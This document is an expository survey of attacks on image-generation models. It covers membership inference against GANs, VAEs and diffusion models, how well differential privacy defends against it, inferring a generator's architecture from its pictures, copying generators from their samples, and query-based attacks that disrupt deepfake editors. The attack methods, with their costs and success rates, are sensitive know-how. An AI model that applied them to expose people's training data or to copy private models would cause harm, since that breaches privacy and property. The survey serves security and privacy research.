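For faces, $L$ combines the squared difference between pixels, LPIPS, and a penalty for latent codes of unusual length. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in two pictures, and so penalises blur. For hospital and location records, Chen and colleagues used only the squared difference.

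Each attacker's search method depended on its access. The output-only attacker collected 20,000 samples and kept the nearest. The attacker with latent access used Powell's method, which needs no gradients and improves the code along one direction at a time, for up to 10 rounds. The white-box attacker used L-BFGS, a standard method that follows gradients, for up to 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues report that the white-box search still needed much less computation than the latent one. An attacker with latent access who ran more than 10 rounds might do better than their results suggest.

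### Correcting for easy pictures

Any generator can copy a plain portrait fairly well, and most will struggle with an elaborate hat. The reconstruction error therefore depends partly on how complicated the picture is, which has nothing to do with membership. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a second GAN, the reference model, on similar data that excludes the records in question. They then subtract its error:

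$$L_{cal}(x) = L(x, R(x|G_v)) - L(x, R(x|G_r))$$

$R(x|G_v)$ is the closest copy of $x$ that the search finds with the target generator, and $R(x|G_r)$ is the closest copy it finds with the reference.

Suppose the target copies the plain portrait with an error of 0.10 and the hat with an error of 0.30. Based on these errors alone, the portrait looks more like a member. But if the reference model's errors are 0.11 and 0.40, subtracting them gives calibrated errors of −0.01 and −0.10. The hat is then the better candidate, because the target copies it much more closely than a model that never trained on it does.

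Calibration helped the white-box attacker most. Against a GAN called PGGAN, it raised the attack's score from 0.59 to 0.68 with white-box access, but only from 0.53 to 0.54 with output-only access. The white-box attacker knew the target's architecture and built a reference model of the same design, while the other attackers used the same reference model against every target, a PGGAN trained on a different collection of faces. Some of the white-box advantage may come from knowing the architecture, which developers often publish even when they keep the weights private.

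### Results on faces

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for models trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs. The scores are AUCs (areas under the ROC curve), which measure the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. VAEGAN is a VAE-GAN hybrid, and the bottom three models are ordinary GANs.

| Model | Output-only | Latent | White-box | Full-model |
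|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| VAEGAN | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| PGGAN | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| WGANGP | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| DCGAN | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The first three columns show Chen and colleagues' calibrated attack. The last column shows older attacks by other researchers: a discriminator attack on the GANs and VAEGAN, and Hilprecht and colleagues' reconstruction attack on the VAE. Two of the scores fall when the attacker gains access because the attack itself changes. Someone who has the whole VAE can still run the white-box attack and score 0.94.

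Hiding the weights made a very large difference for the VAE, where an attacker with only samples did little better than guessing. It made a moderate difference for PGGAN and almost none for DCGAN. Chen and colleagues suggest that DCGAN resists attack because it makes poor pictures. If a model cannot reproduce many of its training photographs, the reconstruction error is weak evidence of whether a photograph was in the training set.

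Much of the attackers' gain came from controlling the latent code. This raised the score for WGANGP from 0.54 to 0.63, and access to the weights added only another 0.03. For the VAE, controlling the code provided about half of the total gain. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers but lets customers adjust the code therefore loses part of the protection.

These scores come from the easier of two tests, in which Chen and colleagues put all of a person's photographs in the training set or left them all out, so the attacker was in effect looking for people. In the harder test, they chose photographs at random. Without calibration, the scores for PGGAN were then 0.51 with output-only access and 0.54 with white-box access. They write that white-box access adds at least 0.03, but their table supports this only for the easier test. With random photographs, it added 0.02 for WGANGP and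 0.01 for DCGAN.

### Why discriminators and VAE decoders leak

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), the first study of membership inference against generative models, introduced the discriminator attack. The attacker has the GAN's discriminator and a collection of records, and knows roughly how many of the records were in the training set. The attacker scores every record with the discriminator and guesses that the highest-scoring ones were in the training set. If the training set had 1,323 photographs, the attacker picks the top 1,323.

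Hayes and colleagues call this a white-box attack, but it corresponds to full-model access in Chen and colleagues' scheme. Hayes and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of correct guesses. Every target in the table is a DCGAN. LFW is a collection of faces, CIFAR-10 has small pictures of animals and vehicles, and the retina scans come from people with diabetic eye disease.

| Attacker's access | LFW | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
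|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Samples only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Samples, plus some known members and non-members | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The discriminator leaks so much because it is trained to tell real pictures from the generator's. Memorising the real pictures is an effective way to do this, and the attack relies on that memorisation. In one of Hayes and colleagues' experiments on faces, the attack was 80% accurate after 100 passes through the training data and 98% accurate after 400.

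The gap between attacks on the discriminator and attacks on the generator is widest on hospital records. Chen and colleagues trained a WGANGP on 8,192 intensive care patients. Their attack using the generator's weights had an AUC of 0.59, while the one using the discriminator had an AUC of 0.98. A hospital that published only this generator would reveal fairly little about who its patients were, but publishing the discriminator as well would reveal almost everything.

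Some discriminators reveal less about the training data. Hayes and colleagues also attacked BEGAN, a GAN whose discriminator tries to reconstruct each picture instead of scoring it directly. The attack was only 19% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 10% for guessing, but 62% accurate on faces.

A plain VAE has no discriminator, but its decoder is trained much more directly on the data than a GAN's generator is. The reconstruction term in the loss pushes the decoder to produce a close copy of each training photograph from some code. A gradient search can find that code, while a random sample is unlikely to land near it, which would explain the jump from 0.54 to 0.94. Chen and colleagues also attribute the high scores of the VAE and VAEGAN to the reconstruction objective.

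Withholding the encoder would not have prevented the attack that scored 0.94, because it used only the decoder. To protect the training data, a VAE's owner has to keep the decoder private, which means running the model for other people instead of giving it to them.

### When the samples are enough

Hiding the model does little to protect its training data if the samples are near-copies of that data. This tends to happen when the training set is small, because the model can memorise all of it. Chen and colleagues varied the number of training examples for PGGAN, trained on faces, and MEDGAN, a GAN for medical records. Each patient's record was a list of 1,071 yes-or-no entries. The scores below are AUCs without calibration.

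| Training examples | PGGAN, output-only | PGGAN, white-box | MEDGAN, output-only | MEDGAN, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 8,192 | not tested | not tested | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 | not tested | not tested |

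When PGGAN was trained on up to about 1,000 faces, hiding its weights had no effect on the attack. With 20,000 faces, the attack barely worked even with access to the weights. For training sets between those sizes, access to the weights raised the attack's score by at most 0.04.

Hiding the weights can protect a small dataset. Against a MEDGAN trained on 512 patients, an attacker scored 0.54 using only the samples and 0.72 with the weights as well. The protection did not come from the records being medical, because the attacker scored 0.87 against a WGANGP trained on 512 records of the same kind, with or without the weights. A hospital therefore could not tell from the size of its dataset whether its model's samples were safe to publish, and would have to attack the model to find out.

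A reference model can also make up for missing weights. When Chen and colleagues trained the WGANGP on 2,048 patients, the uncalibrated attack scored 0.68 with samples alone and 0.80 with weights. Calibration raised the score with samples alone to 0.84. They warn that when a training set has fewer than about 10,000 records, releasing either the model or its samples is very likely to compromise the members' privacy.

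Hayes and colleagues found another attack that doesn't need the weights. The attacker trains a new GAN on the target's samples and uses its discriminator in place of the target's. This discriminator learns to give high scores to pictures like the target's output. If the target imitates its training pictures too closely, those pictures get high scores too. The attacker then sorts the suspect records by score, as before.

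The substitute was much weaker than the real discriminator, but it found about 40% of the training faces, while guessing would have found 10%. It also worked when the attacker's GAN had a different architecture from the target. Hayes and colleagues needed 1.6 million samples and about 42 minutes on one graphics card. They estimated that the samples would cost US$2,352, based on Google's price for a different kind of machine-learning service. An owner who limits the number of samples per customer could make this attack harder, whether or not they withhold the weights.

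Knowing about the data can help an attacker more than knowing about the model. On retina scans, the substitute model identified training scans with 22% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 81% when the attacker already knew 30% of the training scans and 30% of the scans outside the training set. An insurer or a former hospital employee might have such knowledge even if the model's internals were withheld.

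### Diffusion models

Most leading image generators are now diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to a picture and adjusts a network, the denoiser, to predict the noise. The amount of noise depends on a number called the timestep, $t$. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and gradually removes it. A latent diffusion model adds and removes noise in a VAE's latent codes instead of in pixels.

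This design creates a kind of access that GANs don't have. Many attacks need to give the denoiser a noisy picture of the attacker's choice and see the noise it predicts, but do not need gradients. Researchers call this grey-box access. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, describe an attack that needs just one such query. It scores a picture $x$ by the size of the predicted noise:

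$$A(x,t) = \lVert \hat{\varepsilon}_\theta(x,t) \rVert$$

The predicted noise depends on the gap between the picture and a weighted average of nearby training pictures. If the picture was in the training set and $t$ is small, the average is almost the picture itself, so the predicted noise is small. The gap is usually larger for a picture the model has not seen.

Rao and colleagues say that their attack works on models with public weights, but not on services that hide the denoiser's predictions and the timestep. Against a latent diffusion model, the attacker also needs the encoder to convert the picture into a code. *DIME* (2026) presents another attack of this type and notes that some hosted services might allow the necessary queries. But in practice, grey-box attackers often have the weights. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) says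 that grey-box and white-box attacks often differ in method rather than access, since attacks on the intermediate steps generally assume a local copy of the model and avoid gradients to save computation.

Gradients seem to make attacks stronger. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (Guo, Han and Wu, 2026) compares a grey-box attack called SecMI with GSA, a white-box attack that uses the gradients of the denoiser's weights. Guo, Han and Wu trained diffusion models on half of each of four image collections and kept the other half as non-members. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large public model. The table gives AUCs for GSA and for the version of SecMI that uses a neural network to make the final decision.

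| Training data | SecMI (grey-box) | GSA (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| STL-10 (varied photographs) | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| CelebA | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Aerial photographs | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.68 |

An attacker who wants to be sure about a few people may care more about false alarms than about the AUC. On CIFAR-10, when Guo and colleagues allowed only 1% of non-members to be wrongly flagged as members, GSA found 24% of the members and SecMI found 8%.

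A contest gives the best recent comparison between attacks that use a model's weights and attacks that use only its samples. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, asked entrants to attack diffusion models that produce artificial bank records. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 submissions from 71 participants. Each attack was scored by the share of training records it identified while wrongly flagging 10% of the records not used in training, so random guessing would score 10%. One team won all four tracks.

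| Data | Best score with weights | Best score with samples only |
|---|---|---|
| A single table of transactions | 46% | 25% |
| Several linked tables | 35% | 23% |

*Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method. SecMI, which was designed for images, did little better than guessing on the single-table model, so Wu and colleagues instead measured how well the denoiser predicted 300 different patterns of noise at seven timesteps. They fed the resulting 2,100 errors for each record into a small neural network, which they trained using practice models whose training records the organisers had revealed. When they didn't have the target's weights, they trained their own diffusion model on its samples and measured the errors on that model.

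In this contest, withholding the weights removed roughly half of the attackers' advantage over guessing (58% for the single table and 48% for the linked tables), but the attack remained useful. The contest favored attackers by giving them practice models with known members, which few real attackers would have. Evidence about latent diffusion was limited because most entrants attacked a model that works directly on the data, and Shafieinejad and colleagues could not say whether the contest's latent model was safer or had just received less attention.

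The pattern does not hold for the enormous datasets used in the first stage of training a public image generator. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of Stable Diffusion on this data. On versions 1.2 to 1.5, attacks that used the denoiser's internal signals scored between 0.48 and 0.56. Their own attack, which used only finished pictures, scored about 0.66.

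Qi and colleagues' attack alters the caption instead of the picture. A language model rewrites the caption several ways, the generator makes pictures from each version, and the attacker checks how closely they resemble the original picture. If the original was in the training data, the generator tends to produce pictures close to it even when the caption is reworded. Qi and colleagues argue that small changes to the picture are less revealing because the VAE's encoder smooths them away and the added noise hides what is left, whereas the caption reaches the denoiser without any noise.

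This shows that hiding the weights does not guarantee protection, but it is weak evidence that the weights are useless to an attacker, because anyone who has them can also run the caption attack, and Qi and colleagues' comparison did not include GSA. When Qi and colleagues judged pictures in groups of 30 instead of one at a time, the AUC rose above 0.95, which would be enough for a photographer to check whether a developer had used a whole portfolio. The attack also appeared to work on closed models from OpenAI and Google, although outsiders can't be certain which pictures those companies used.

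A public autoencoder may give attackers information they have not yet learned to use. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) reports that latent diffusion models memorise more in some parts of the code space than in others. The pattern closely follows how much the decoder stretches or compresses the space at each point, which anyone with the decoder's weights can calculate.

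### Training that limits what a model reveals

Differential privacy protects training data without relying on secrecy. It requires that adding or removing any one record should make little difference to the finished model. Let $M$ be the training program, $D$ and $D'$ two training sets that differ by one record, and $S$ any set of possible finished models. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

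$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has every weight and unlimited computing power. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. If $\varepsilon$ is 10, the calculated limit is more than 100%, so the guarantee sets no useful limit at that false-alarm rate.

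The usual method limits the size of each record's gradient at every training step, so that no record has too much influence, and then adds random noise. The noise hides the contribution of any one record, but it also makes the model perform worse.

Chen and colleagues tried this on PGGAN. Training took about ten times as long, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose slightly from 14.9 to 15.6. They could add only a tiny amount of noise before the faces looked bad, and the resulting $\varepsilon$ was above 10 billion, which is no formal protection. They did not report attacks on other models with this defence because it made the output unacceptable.

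The noise still made the attack less effective, lowering the white-box score from 0.68 to 0.59 and the output-only score from 0.54 to 0.53. Hiding the weights of the undefended model did more, lowering the attacker's score from 0.68 to 0.54. The noise also helped little when the training set was small. With 512 faces, the white-box attack still scored 0.98.

Hayes and colleagues tested a different private GAN with stronger settings. Their discriminator attack did no better than guessing when $\varepsilon$ was 1.5, but was up to 85% accurate when $\varepsilon$ was 28.3. The pictures were very bad whenever $\varepsilon$ was below 10, so the GAN could not offer both privacy and good pictures.

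Private training had smaller drawbacks in Guo and colleagues' more recent tests on diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, it took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and worsened the FID from 18.2 to 22.1. It cut SecMI's score from 0.79 to 0.54, but GSA's only from 0.86 to 0.75. They chose a setting that kept the pictures close to their original quality, and more noise would have protected the data better. At that setting, a developer using private training would still have good reason to withhold the weights.

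Guo and colleagues' own defence leaves out some groups of training pictures at the timesteps where the model seems most likely to memorise them. It lowered GSA's score to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, slightly improved the generated pictures, and took about as long to train as differential privacy. An attacker who knew which pictures it had left out did better, but still worse than against an undefended model. Unlike differential privacy, the defence has no mathematical guarantee against untried attacks.

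Models with the same $\varepsilon$ can also leak different amounts in practice. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models leak more than GANs at the same $\varepsilon$, and attributes this to how they are trained. The guarantee limits the worst case, and a GAN's generator may stay further below that limit because it never receives the training data directly.

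## Can an attacker recover the hidden parts, or do without them?

Keeping a model's weights private protects it only if attackers cannot get what they need in other ways. They can examine the model's outputs for clues to its design or use those outputs to train a copy. They can also prepare an attack on a different model and hope that it carries over, or estimate the hidden model's gradients by submitting many slightly different inputs. Researchers have tried all of these methods on image generators, and several of the attacks worked, although no experiment recovered the original weights.

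### Guessing the design from a picture

A generator leaves faint, regular patterns in its pictures, as a camera's sensor leaves its own noise. The architecture also affects the visible content. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) compares several diffusion models trained on the same 1,000 photographs of celebrities and started from the same random noise. The models differed only by small changes to the denoiser's layout, but they produced clearly different pictures.

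In *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models*, Asnani, Yin and colleagues (2021) tried to infer a model's design from a picture it made, a task they call model parsing. They collected 1,000 pictures from each of 116 public generators, including 81 GANs and 13 VAEs, and recorded 25 facts about each generator. Fifteen describe the architecture, such as the number of layers, the number of weights and whether some connections skip layers. The other ten record which types of loss function the developers used.

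The system built by Asnani and colleagues consists of two networks. The fingerprint estimation network takes a generated picture and returns another of the same size, which should contain only the generator's traces. Nobody knows what a true fingerprint looks like, so they had no correct examples to train the network on. They instead trained it to produce fingerprints with four properties that earlier research had led them to expect: faintness, little coarse detail, a strong, fine repeating pattern, and similar energy in the horizontal and vertical directions.

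The parsing network predicts the 25 facts from the fingerprint. Asnani and colleagues sorted the training generators into groups with similar designs. One branch of the network predicts the typical values for the generator's group, and another predicts how this generator differs from them. For example, if the group averages 30 layers and the predicted difference is −4, the network predicts 26 layers. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the type of normalisation, a further small network selects which branch's prediction to use.

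Asnani and colleagues trained the system on 104 generators and tested it on the other 12, then repeated this with three more test groups. The table compares the full system with simpler alternatives. The numerical facts, such as the number of layers, are scaled so that 0 is the smallest value in the collection and 1 is the largest.

| Method | Average error on numerical facts | Accuracy on other architecture facts | Accuracy on loss functions |
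|---|---|---|---|
| Same system, trained on shuffled answers | 0.184 | 57.5% | 71.6% |
| Always guessing the average or the most common answer | 0.164 | 60.4% | 73.6% |
| System without the four fingerprint rules | 0.170 | 66.3% | 76.3% |
| Full system | 0.149 | 70.6% | 79.2% |

The pictures reveal something about the generator's design, but not much. Always guessing the most common answer would be right about the loss functions 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the full system. The generators had between 5 and 95 layers, so an error of 0.149 of that range is about 13 layers. The number of weights ranged from 0.36 million to 267 million, so the same error is about 40 million weights.

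Asnani and colleagues suggest that model parsing would become practical with a numerical error below 0.1 and an F1 score above 90%. The F1 score falls when a system misses a feature or reports one that isn't there. They chose this standard because the two most similar generators in their collection differed in 2 of the 15 architectural details. Their system scored 72% on architecture and 81% on loss functions. They did not try to recover the weights, since a typical network has millions of them.

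*Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (Guo, Asnani and colleagues, 2023) improved the predictions by accounting for relationships between design choices. For example, a model with more layers usually has more weights, and developers seldom use two similar loss functions at once. The system represents each possible answer as a point in a network and links answers that often occur together, so evidence for one answer affects the others. It also examines the picture at full resolution throughout, because shrinking it can destroy the traces.

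Guo, Asnani and colleagues tested both systems on a larger collection of 140 generators, which included diffusion models. The new system was 77.5% accurate on architecture and 83.3% on loss functions, compared with 70.8% and 78.9% for the old one, and it reduced the numerical error from 0.139 to 0.120. These results still fall short of the standard for practical use. The new system also cannot name a component missing from its original list, so an unusual design would be harder to expose.

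Recognising a known model is much easier than describing an unknown one. Guo, Asnani and colleagues used a network to classify faces as real or as coming from one of four known GANs, and it was right 99.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 88.1% when they added two more GANs. An attacker could use such a network against a company that runs a generator whose weights are public under its own brand. If the attacker recognises the generator, they can download the weights, and the company gains nothing by hiding its copy.

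Investigators can also group pictures by source without knowing any of the generators. In *EchoTrace*, Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato (2026) sorted unlabelled face images from two collections, each made by ten generators, and estimated the number of generators with an average error of about one. Their method does not predict the architecture, but an attacker could use this kind of sorting to judge whether two services probably run the same model, and so whether an attack on one is worth trying on the other.

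### Copying a generator from its samples

An attacker who wants a working generator does not need to know how the original was built. In *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hu and Pang (2021) collected 50,000 generated pictures from each target GAN and trained a new GAN on them. They used two designs, PGGAN and SNGAN, both as targets and as copies. They trained the targets on CelebA faces or photographs of churches, all reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

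They measured the quality of the copies with the FID, the image-quality score used earlier to judge private training. It compares two collections of pictures. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its content. The FID treats the lists from each collection as a bell-shaped cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a table recording how much the numbers spread and vary together. The distance between collections 1 and 2 is

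$$FID = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. If Inception produced just one number per picture, the FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Two collections with the same averages and spreads have an FID of zero, even if they have no picture in common.

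Hu and Pang used the FID to measure two distances. They use "accuracy" for the distance between the copy's pictures and the target's pictures, and "fidelity" for the distance between the copy's pictures and the real photographs in the target's training set. Lower values are better for both. The table gives the results for faces.

| Target | Copy | Accuracy: copy to target | Fidelity: copy to training photographs | Target to training photographs |
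|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 | 3.40 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 | 3.40 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 | 7.60 |

The PGGAN copy of a PGGAN came very close to its target (a distance of 1.02), although it was trained on 50,000 pictures and the target on more than 200,000. Sharing an architecture helped, but a PGGAN copy of an SNGAN was also good, with a distance of 1.39. SNGAN copies of both targets were worse, even when the target was also an SNGAN. An attacker therefore seems to gain more from using a good architecture than from using the target's, so hiding the architecture does little to prevent copying.

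Hiding the latent codes does not help either, because the copy learns only from finished pictures. When an attacker drew the codes from the wrong distribution, the copy was just as good (0.98 against 1.02).

Matching the training photographs was harder. Hu and Pang sorted the pictures into 30 kinds and found that the target produced too many of the common kinds and too few of the rare ones. The copies exaggerated both errors. Increasing the number of samples from 50,000 to 90,000 reduced the PGGAN copy's distance from the training photographs only from 4.93 to 4.44, still well above the target's own 3.40. Adding 30% of the real training photographs to the original 50,000 samples reduced the distance to 3.78.

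Another reason to withhold the discriminator is that it helps an attacker match the training data. Hu and Pang used a target's discriminator to discard less realistic samples before training a copy of the model. In a toy problem where they knew the correct distribution, this raised the share of good samples from 94.15% to 95.64%. On images of faces and churches, copies made with both the discriminator and some real photographs generally matched the training data better than copies made with the photographs alone.

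An imperfect copy can still be valuable. Hu and Pang copied a StyleGAN trained on more than three million bedroom photographs, again using 50,000 samples, and then trained the copy further on classroom photographs. The resulting generator had an FID of 16.47, compared with 20.34 for one trained on classrooms from scratch. The attacker gained some of the benefit of the three million bedroom photographs without collecting them.

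Copying a generator is also cheap. At the price per sample Hayes and colleagues estimated, 50,000 samples would cost about US$74, not including training the copy.

### Limiting or spoiling the samples

Hu and Pang think limiting the number of samples is the only real way to stop an attacker from matching a generator's output, since a new GAN can learn from whatever samples the attacker gets. With 10,000 samples, an SNGAN copy of a PGGAN had distances above 10 from both the target's pictures and the training photographs. But a limit on each customer does not stop customers from pooling their samples, or an attacker from collecting pictures other people posted.

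Hu and Pang tried changing what customers receive to make copies less faithful to the training data. In one method, when a customer submits many latent codes, the owner picks two, generates pictures from nine points on the line between them, and repeats this until there are enough pictures. The customer gets a series of similar faces instead of a varied sample. A more elaborate version moves each code in directions that change recognisable features, such as age or hairstyle.

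The other methods change the finished pictures. Hu and Pang added random noise, blurred the pictures slightly, or compressed them as JPEG files. They also made small changes that caused an image classifier to label every face as a goldfish.

All six methods made copies of a PGGAN worse. Random noise and the changes to recognisable features kept working as the attacker collected more samples, while the other methods became less effective. Hu and Pang warn that an attacker might be able to remove the noise. These defences also affect honest customers, since someone who wants 1,000 varied faces to test a program would have little use for hundreds of near-duplicates.

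### Practising on a different model

An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means crafting an adversarial example on a model they already have, called a surrogate, and then using it on the hidden target. Crafting the example requires no queries to the target, so the target's owner can't notice the attack until the example is used. Transfer attacks can work because separately trained models often learn some of the same weaknesses.

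In much of the research on transfer to image generators, the "attacker" is someone protecting their own photograph, who alters it slightly before posting it so that a deepfake program can't edit it convincingly. *LEAT* (2023) tested this with 500 photographs. The researchers computed changes that worked on four known deepfake models, then applied them to StarGAN, a face-editing GAN treated as unknown. The changes disrupted StarGAN's output more than random noise of the same strength did. Using several surrogate models makes sense because a weakness that four models share is more likely to exist in a fifth.

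Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical Disruption of Image Translation Deepfake Networks* that to train a surrogate, an attacker must know roughly what type of network the target is and what kind of edit it makes, and must have training data similar to the target's, often tens of thousands of labelled pictures. Someone trying to protect a photograph from a program that removes clothes is unlikely to have such data, and might not want to build such a program.

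In *Attack as the Best Defense*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that surrogates did not help attacks on three image-editing GANs. They compared a search that used only queries with one that also used guidance from a surrogate of the same design as the target. The surrogate reduced the success rate from 71% to 69% on one target and from 88% to 78% on another, and left it at 23% on the third. They attribute this to the difficulty of transferring gradients between models that produce whole pictures. However, they trained each surrogate on only 100 pictures, so the test provides little evidence about what a well-trained surrogate could do.

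Whether an attacker can do without a VAE's hidden parts depends on whether they alter a picture or a latent code. Suppose a developer flips the sign of one number in every code and adjusts the decoder to match. The VAE behaves exactly as before and has the same loss, so training doesn't favor either version. Two separately trained VAEs can therefore give the same picture very different codes, and a code forged for one will probably produce an unrelated picture in the other.

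An altered picture has a better chance of transferring, because the target's encoder converts it into a code. The attack should work if the attacker's encoder and the target's respond strongly to the same pixel patterns. Madden and colleagues' file collisions carried over only between closely related encoders, which suggests that transfer can vary considerably from one pair of encoders to another. It is unclear how well altered pictures would transfer between the encoders of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

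A copy made by Hu and Pang's method has the same limitation as a separately trained VAE. It was trained on pictures without their codes, so its codes have no fixed relation to the target's. An attacker with latent access could instead train the copy on pairs of codes and pictures, which should largely remove the problem.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker who can submit inputs and see the results does not need a surrogate model. They can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and checking whether the result gets closer to what they want.

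The simplest method changes one input number at a time. If $L(x)$ is the attacker's loss for the input $x$, and $e_i$ is an input with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

for a small step $h$. The attacker needs one query for the unchanged input and another for each number in it. For the two-pixel encoder described earlier, three queries would give the gradient exactly, provided that the attacker could see the code.

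A 64-by-64-pixel colour picture contains 12,288 numbers, so one gradient takes 12,289 queries. The attacker must measure a new gradient after each step, so an attack of 20 steps would take 245,780 queries. For a generator whose latent code has 512 numbers, one gradient takes 513 queries and 20 steps take 10,260.

Letting customers choose latent codes can cut the number of queries needed for an attack that estimates gradients by a factor of about 24. If the codes are very short, hiding the decoder's weights would give little protection. The VAE in one of Lu and Chen's experiments had codes of ten numbers, so an attacker could estimate each gradient with 11 queries.

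Attackers can save queries by accepting a rougher estimate. Yeh and colleagues start from a standard method that measures the slope in $q$ random directions, $u_1$ to $u_q$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x+\delta u_i) - L(x-\delta u_i)}{2\delta}\,u_i$$

The attacker tests each direction with two queries, one on either side of the current picture. If the loss gets worse in one direction, the attacker uses the opposite direction instead, and adding up the results for all the directions gives an estimate of the best one. For a picture made of 12,288 numbers and 100 directions at right angles to one another, a step along this estimate typically has about 9% of the effect of the best step of the same length. That is about ten times the effect of a step in a single random direction, and it takes only 200 queries.

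Yeh and colleagues found a further shortcut for programs that edit pictures. They wanted the program to return the original photograph unedited. If $T(x)$ is the program's output and $x_0$ is the original photograph, the attacker wants to reduce $\lVert T(x) - x_0\rVert_2^2$. The gradient is $2J^T a$, where $a = T(x) - x_0$ is the remaining unwanted edit. $J$ is a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes, and $J^T$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped.

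The attacker cannot compute $J^T a$ without the weights, but can use $Ja$ instead. An editing program mostly uses each input pixel to produce the output pixel in the same position, so $J$ is close to a diagonal matrix, which stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. To measure $Ja$, the attacker adds a small amount of the unwanted edit to the picture, submits it, and sees how the output changes. This takes one extra query. On a GAN that turns black hair blond, this substitution alone raised the success rate from 71% to 81%.

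### How many queries an attack takes

*Disrupting Image Translation Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (Yeh, 2020) distinguishes two ways to interfere with an editing program. A nullifying attack makes the program return the photograph almost unchanged, while a distorting attack makes it produce an obviously spoiled picture. Success is easier to define for a distorting attack, but the fake may still be usable if the damage falls on the background and someone crops it out.

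In the 2021 experiments, Yeh and colleagues ran nullifying attacks on three CycleGAN models, using 100 photographs for each model and up to 100,000 queries per photograph. An attack counted as successful if it removed at least 75% of the edit, measured by the squared difference between the output and the original.

Ruiz and colleagues attacked two other face-editing GANs. They nullified the edits of GANimation, which changes facial expressions, and distorted the output of StarGAN, which changes features such as hair colour. They tried several existing methods, including SimBA, which changes one pixel at a time and keeps any change that helps, without estimating a gradient.

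In their own method, Leaking Transferable Perturbations (LTP), the attacker first uses ordinary query attacks on a small set of photographs and finds the patterns that the successful changes have in common. On each new photograph, the attacker tries these patterns first and returns to changing single pixels only when the patterns stop helping. The table gives results from both teams. LaS-GSA is Yeh and colleagues' full method.

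| Target | Aim | Method | Average queries per photograph | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN, black hair to blond | Nullify | LaS-GSA | 42,917 | 85% |
| CycleGAN, adds glasses | Nullify | LaS-GSA | 40,298 | 95% |
| CycleGAN, blue shirt to red | Nullify | LaS-GSA | 79,934 | 40% |
| GANimation | Nullify | LaS-GSA | 3,767 | 82.1% |
| GANimation | Nullify | SimBA | 551 | 97.9% |
| GANimation | Nullify | LTP, after warm-up | 231 | 98.8% |
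| StarGAN | Distort | SimBA | 444 | 100% |
| StarGAN | Distort | LTP, after warm-up | 136 | 100% |

The averages for LTP leave out the queries used in its warm-up. By Ruiz and colleagues' figures, the warm-up took about 106,000 queries for GANimation and 46,000 for StarGAN. LTP saves about 300 queries per photograph compared with the next most efficient method, so it makes up for the warm-up after roughly 350 photographs on GANimation and 150 on StarGAN. Someone who wants to alter one photograph would do better with SimBA. For a service that protects many people's photographs, the warm-up soon adds a negligible number of queries per photograph. After the warm-up, about half of the GANimation attacks needed fewer than 20 queries each.

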